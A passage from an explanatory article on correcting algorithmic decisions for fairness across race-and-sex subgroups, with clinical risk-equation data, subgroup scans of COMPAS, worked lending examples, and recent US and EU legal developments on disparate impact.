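*Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*, a study of the US military health system, also reports how many men and women changed category. The new race-free equation moved 2,409 Black adults into the range for moderate to severe chronic kidney disease, 1,822 of them men and 587 women. It moved 8,383 other adults out of that range, 6,675 of them men and 1,708 women.

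Men and women of the same race therefore moved in the same direction, as one would expect when an equation drops a race term that applied to both sexes. The counts do not show whether a Black woman was more likely than a Black man to change category, because that also depends on how many of each the health system treats. (The study's text says that the people who moved into the disease range were more likely to be male than those who moved out, but its own figures show the opposite: 24.4% of the first set were women, compared with 20.4% of the second.)

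### Updating a heart-risk equation for veterans

For heart disease, *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs* reports rates for all four subgroups of US veterans. It re-estimated a standard equation on veterans' records because the original overestimated risk in every subgroup. It did not remove race from the equation, so it is not direct evidence about that change. The table shows how many patients the updated equation put in a lower risk category, which can mean that a doctor no longer recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol.

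| Subgroup | Patients | Moved to a lower category |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,136,161 | 18.6% |
| Black men | 218,463 | 13.6% |
| White women | 44,399 | 3.9% |
| Black women | 16,034 | 5.2% |

The update moved 18% of white patients and 13% of Black patients to a lower category. These rates mostly reflect men, who make up about 96% of the sample. But Black women were a third more likely than white women to move down.

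## Choosing a correction

Results for groups and subgroups can differ, as they did for the veterans, so anyone choosing a correction has to decide early whose rates to equalize.

### Groups or every subgroup

Equalizing groups takes less data than equalizing every subgroup, but it can leave gaps within a group, such as the 20-point gap between majority and minority women in the second four-subgroup example. Equalizing every subgroup closes these gaps, but only if the institution has enough people in each subgroup to set reliable thresholds.

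One calculation helps with the choice. Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, measure the interaction between two attributes from the four subgroups' selection rates:

interaction = minority women − majority women − minority men + majority men

In the first four-subgroup example, the interaction is 24 − 44 − 56 + 76 = 0, so one race term and one sex term are enough. In the second, it is 50 − 50 − 30 + 70 = 40 points, so the lender needs a threshold for each subgroup. Small samples also make the interaction hard to estimate. With 50 people in each subgroup, its standard error is about 14 points, twice that of a single rate.

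After the race correction in the second example, there is no gap by race or by sex, but the interaction is still 40 points (60 − 40 − 40 + 60). Kanubala and Valera define an interaction without either gap as intersectional discrimination.

In tests on artificial loan data, common measures of subgroup fairness responded more strongly to separate race and sex effects that add up than to an interaction between race and sex. A lender that wants to know whether a correction has removed an interaction should calculate the interaction directly.

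### Kong's objection to ever finer parity

Kong argues that dividing people into finer subgroups leads to a dilemma. In one of her examples, a hiring model has learned from past promotions to prefer Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees to Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. The company has to decide whether to protect the second subgroup. If it protects every possible combination of attributes, it ends up comparing individuals. If it stops earlier, Kong says, the stopping point is arbitrary, which was the original complaint about fairness gerrymandering.

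Stopping at subgroups with enough data is not neutral either, because past exclusion may be why a subgroup is small. Some people have no category at all. Kong cites a nonbinary traveler's account of airport body scanners. The operator must choose "male" or "female", and either choice sets off an alarm. Comparing recorded subgroups would not reveal this problem.

Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a philosophy program that admits a third of each group. It takes ten white men and one Black woman, so Black women remain as rare among the students as among the applicants. Kong thinks it may be fairer to admit two of the three women, or even all of them.

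The dilemma is strongest against people who expect to pick the subgroups using statistics alone. A company that hired no Black women for decades has a reason to check the results for Black women that doesn't apply to graduates of West Coast universities. Kong's emphasis on racism and sexism supplies that reason, so people can use her argument to choose subgroups as well as to criticize the choice.

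More broadly, she proposes reconsidering what a model is for. A court could use a reoffending score to offer people help instead of to decide how long to detain them. A high score would then bring a benefit, so different people would lose from a higher threshold.

### Finding subgroups nobody listed

An institution can also search its records for badly treated subgroups. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023) describe such a scan in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* and apply it to COMPAS.

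To find subgroups with too many false alarms, the scan looks only at defendants who did not reoffend. It gives each of them an expected chance of a high-risk label:

expected chance = average false positive rate + λ × (person's estimated risk − average risk)

The number λ sets how large a difference in error rates a given difference in risk can justify. Menghani and colleagues calculate it by adding the cost of a false positive to the cost of a false negative, then dividing the sum by the cost of unequal error rates. If all three costs are equal, λ is 2, and a 10-point difference in risk justifies a 20-point difference in false positive rates.

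λ is included because a threshold can turn a small difference in risk into a large difference in errors. If everyone in one group has a 51% risk and everyone in another has a 49% risk, a threshold of 50% labels all of the first group high-risk and none of the second. The risks differ by 2 percentage points and the rates of high-risk labels by 100, which would be justified only if λ were 50 or more.

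The scan then searches for the subgroup whose labels exceed expectations most clearly, given its size. A subgroup can include any set of values for each attribute, such as "under 25 or over 45", so three attributes with two, three and six values give 3 × 7 × 63 = 1,323 subgroups. To avoid checking them all, the scan:

1. starts from a random subgroup;
2. holds every attribute but one fixed and finds the best set of values for that one;
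3. moves on to the next attribute, and continues until the result stops improving;
4. repeats the search from other starting points;
5. runs the same search on randomized data, to see how often chance produces an equally strong result.

On COMPAS, the scans mostly found younger defendants and Black defendants. With a larger λ and repeated corrections, they also found younger women, a subgroup that separate checks by age and sex could miss.

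A search from random starting points can miss the worst subgroup. Matilla and colleagues' software is guaranteed to find the largest discrepancy in the dataset, but it defines discrepancy as the difference between a subgroup's share of the people with good outcomes and its share of those with bad ones. This measure gives more weight to large subgroups. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, including everyone in a subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants, that subgroup accounts for 2% of the refusals and none of the approvals, so its score is only 0.02.

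### When unequal errors are not unfair

A scan can show that a model makes more mistakes about minority women, but the model may not be treating them unfairly. Even the best possible model usually performs differently across subgroups whose circumstances differ, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025).

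Suppose a model correctly estimates each patient's risk of a disease as 10%, 50% or 90%. A yes-or-no prediction will be wrong for 10% of the patients at either extreme and for half of those with a 50% risk. If 20% of majority women and 60% of minority women have a 50% risk, the error rates are 18% and 34%, even though every risk estimate is correct.

As a check, Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting all patients so that their features match those of minority women, then recalculating the error rate. Here, the reweighting puts 60% of the weight on the middle. If the new rate is 34%, the difference in features explains the gap, but if it is 25%, the model does worse for minority women than for other patients with similar features.

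When this approach was tested on US census data, people's features explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups for predicting income. They explained less of it for predicting public health insurance coverage, where adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group.

A model that is equally bad for everyone with the same features will pass the check. Pfohl and colleagues assume that the records are unbiased and represent the people on whom the institution will use the model. A gap explained by features may still call for action if those features differ because of past injustice.

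The reason error rates differ affects which action makes sense. In the disease example, no threshold can make the middle cases more predictable. Forcing error rates to be equal would mostly add mistakes about majority women, while a better medical test would help the patients in the middle.

### Together or in stages

Correcting for one attribute at a time lets an institution check the effect of each correction separately. It also lets the institution start with the attribute it has data on, which may be years before it has data on the other. But people who apply between the two corrections are scored with only the first one applied, even if the order of the corrections doesn't affect the final scores.

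Suppose the lender in the first four-subgroup example waits a year between steps and receives 1,000 applications from each subgroup that year. If it corrects for race first, 100 fewer majority women get a loan than with no correction, whereas the full correction would give loans to 60 more. If it corrects for sex first, 160 fewer minority men get a loan, compared with 60 fewer under the full correction. Correcting for sex first is better for minority women, who started with the lowest rate, because their interim rate is 40% rather than 34%.

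The lender could instead apply both corrections at half strength for the first year. The selection rates would then be 63% for majority men, 47% for majority women, 53% for minority men and 37% for minority women. Majority women would gain from the start, and minority men would lose 30 loans instead of 160. For anyone who needs to phase in a correction, this seems a better default than correcting for one attribute at a time, unless the law or missing data prevents it.

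Correcting one subgroup at a time can also make another subgroup look worse by comparison, as Menghani and colleagues note. Suppose three equally large subgroups have false positive rates of 40%, 30% and 20%. The subgroup at 30% matches the average of the other two. If the institution lowers the 40% rate to 25%, that average falls to 22.5%, and the subgroup at 30% is now 7.5 points above it. The decisions for its members haven't changed, but the next scan may flag it.

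### A fixed number of places

If a college has a fixed number of places, each applicant admitted because of a correction displaces another, but a lender may be able to approve more people without rejecting anyone it would otherwise have approved.

In the first four-subgroup example, majority men have the highest approval rate, at 76%. The lender could keep their threshold at 0.50 and raise the other subgroups' rates to 76% with thresholds of 0.40 for minority men, 0.34 for majority women and 0.24 for minority women. With 1,000 people in each subgroup, the lender would make 1,040 more loans, and about 620 of those borrowers would default. Its expected error rate would rise from 35.7% to 40.9%, compared with 37.5% if it equalized approval rates at 50%.

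The main argument for this expansion is that no applicant loses an approval. But a loan may not benefit someone who cannot repay it, so the lender should count the additional borrowers who repay separately from those who default. A smaller expansion would avoid some of the defaults.

When selection harms people, an institution can help them by selecting fewer. Menghani and colleagues tried different thresholds for labeling COMPAS defendants high-risk. The table shows what share of the defendants who did not reoffend were labeled high-risk.

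| Threshold, Black / other defendants | Black | Other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 / 0.45 | 44.8% | 22.0% | 22.8 points |
| 0.50 / 0.45 | 34.3% | 22.0% | 12.3 points |
| 0.45 / 0.40 | 44.8% | 32.5% | 12.3 points |
| 0.50 / 0.40 | 34.3% | 32.5% | 1.8 points |

Changing either threshold alone leaves the same gap of 12.3 points. But raising the threshold for Black defendants reduces false alarms among them, while lowering the threshold for other defendants only creates more. The higher threshold also reduces the share of Black reoffenders whom the score identifies, from 72.0% to 62.8%. A court has to weigh the additional missed reoffenders against the avoided false alarms, and the size of the gap does not help with that decision.

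### Whether the decision may use the attribute

Using race or sex directly gives the most accurate correction, but the law often forbids it, particularly for US employers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1991 it has also banned employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests on any of those grounds. If a hiring model's score counts as a test result, the 1991 rule excludes both group thresholds and optimal transport by group.

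Title VII also allows claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disadvantage. The employer can reply that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would disadvantage the group less.

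An employer can therefore be sued for leaving a gap or for closing it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), for example, the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case.

The federal government is now concerned mainly about corrections. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a formal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues that the threat of disparate-impact claims pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It also argues that a race-neutral change made to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination against members of the group that is "balanced down". The Justice Department says the opinion helps carry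 out an executive order against disparate-impact liability.

If courts accept this argument, excluding race from the model's inputs will not by itself make an attribute-blind correction legally safe. If the first four-subgroup example concerned hiring, the majority women who lost places under the race correction could claim race discrimination, even though they started with below-average scores.

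The Office of Legal Counsel also says that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap can support an inference of discrimination. But an employer who adopts the alternative to narrow a race gap may be altering the racial balance on purpose. The best protection is probably a record showing that the alternative predicts job performance at least as well, because the employer then has a reason other than race for adopting it.

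The opinion does not change the statute. It lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders have also disputed the opinion, arguing that the Supreme Court has long treated the two parts of Title VII as compatible and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

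Federal enforcement has changed more than the statute has:

- In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced that it would end disparate-impact investigations, according to House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats.
- In December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule that removed disparate impact from its regulations for recipients of federal funds. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rule in July 2026, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports.
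- In June 2026 the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers can no longer defend themselves by saying that they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court decisions allowing some such plans still stand.
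- The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines on selection procedures. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, so employers should check whether the agency has kept to that schedule.

In the EU, developers often have to determine first whether they may hold sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, at all. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if the processing is strictly necessary and they first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Equality law still applies to decisions about individuals. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to more systems, so providers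 should check the current text.

Under New York City's 2023 reporting rules for automated hiring tools, employers need an independent audit that compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one. If the second four-subgroup example were a hiring tool, the ratios by race and by sex would both be 100% after the race correction, but the combined ratio would be 40/60, or 67%. That is below four-fifths, which, as Kong notes, US agencies have used as a guideline for adverse impact. The city's rules don't require any particular ratio, and auditors may leave out categories with less than 2% of the data.

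### A table to ask for

Before approving a correction, a decision maker can ask for one table per subgroup. The example table uses invented figures for 1,000 women from the majority racial group who apply for loans, of whom 600 would repay and 400 would default. The correction retrains the model to narrow a race gap.

| Majority women (invented figures) | Before | After | Change | 95% range for the change |
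|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in test data | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | |
| Average score | 0.470 | 0.440 | −0.030 | −0.035 to −0.025 |
| Approved | 440 | 380 | −60 | −84 to −36 |
| Moved up | | | 45 | 32 to 58 |
| Moved down | | | 105 | 86 to 124 |
| Good payers refused | 45.0% | 51.0% | +6.0 points | +3.2 to +8.8 |
| Defaulters approved | 27.5% | 21.5% | −6.0 points | −10.2 to −1.8 |

The correction changed 150 decisions, although the number of approvals fell by only 60. Of the 105 women who lost approval, 56 would have repaid. Another 20 applicants who would repay gained approval, so 36 fewer good payers received a loan.

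The ranges come from comparing the same people before and after. If u is the share who moved up and d the share who moved down, the standard error of the change in the approval rate is

√((u + d − (u − d)²)/n)

With u = 0.045, d = 0.105 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points. Treating the two approval rates as if they came from different people would give 2.2 points and make the result look less certain than it is.

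Even so, the method is too imprecise for a very small subgroup. With the same shares and only 50 people, the change in the approval rate would be between −17 and +5 points, so the lender could not tell whether the subgroup had gained or lost. The lender could combine several years of records or apply the correction on a trial basis, but it should not report the subgroup as unharmed.

The ranges also reflect only the uncertainty from which applicants are in the test set. Retraining the same model can change the decisions for some applicants, so the lender should repeat the table for several training runs.

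Filling in the table requires data on race and sex, even if the model is not allowed to use them. In the United States, the EEOC has proposed ending its requirement that employers report the makeup of their workforce. The employment law firm Littler notes that employers may still survey their workforce voluntarily, and that Colorado will require such reports from July 2027 whatever the federal government does.
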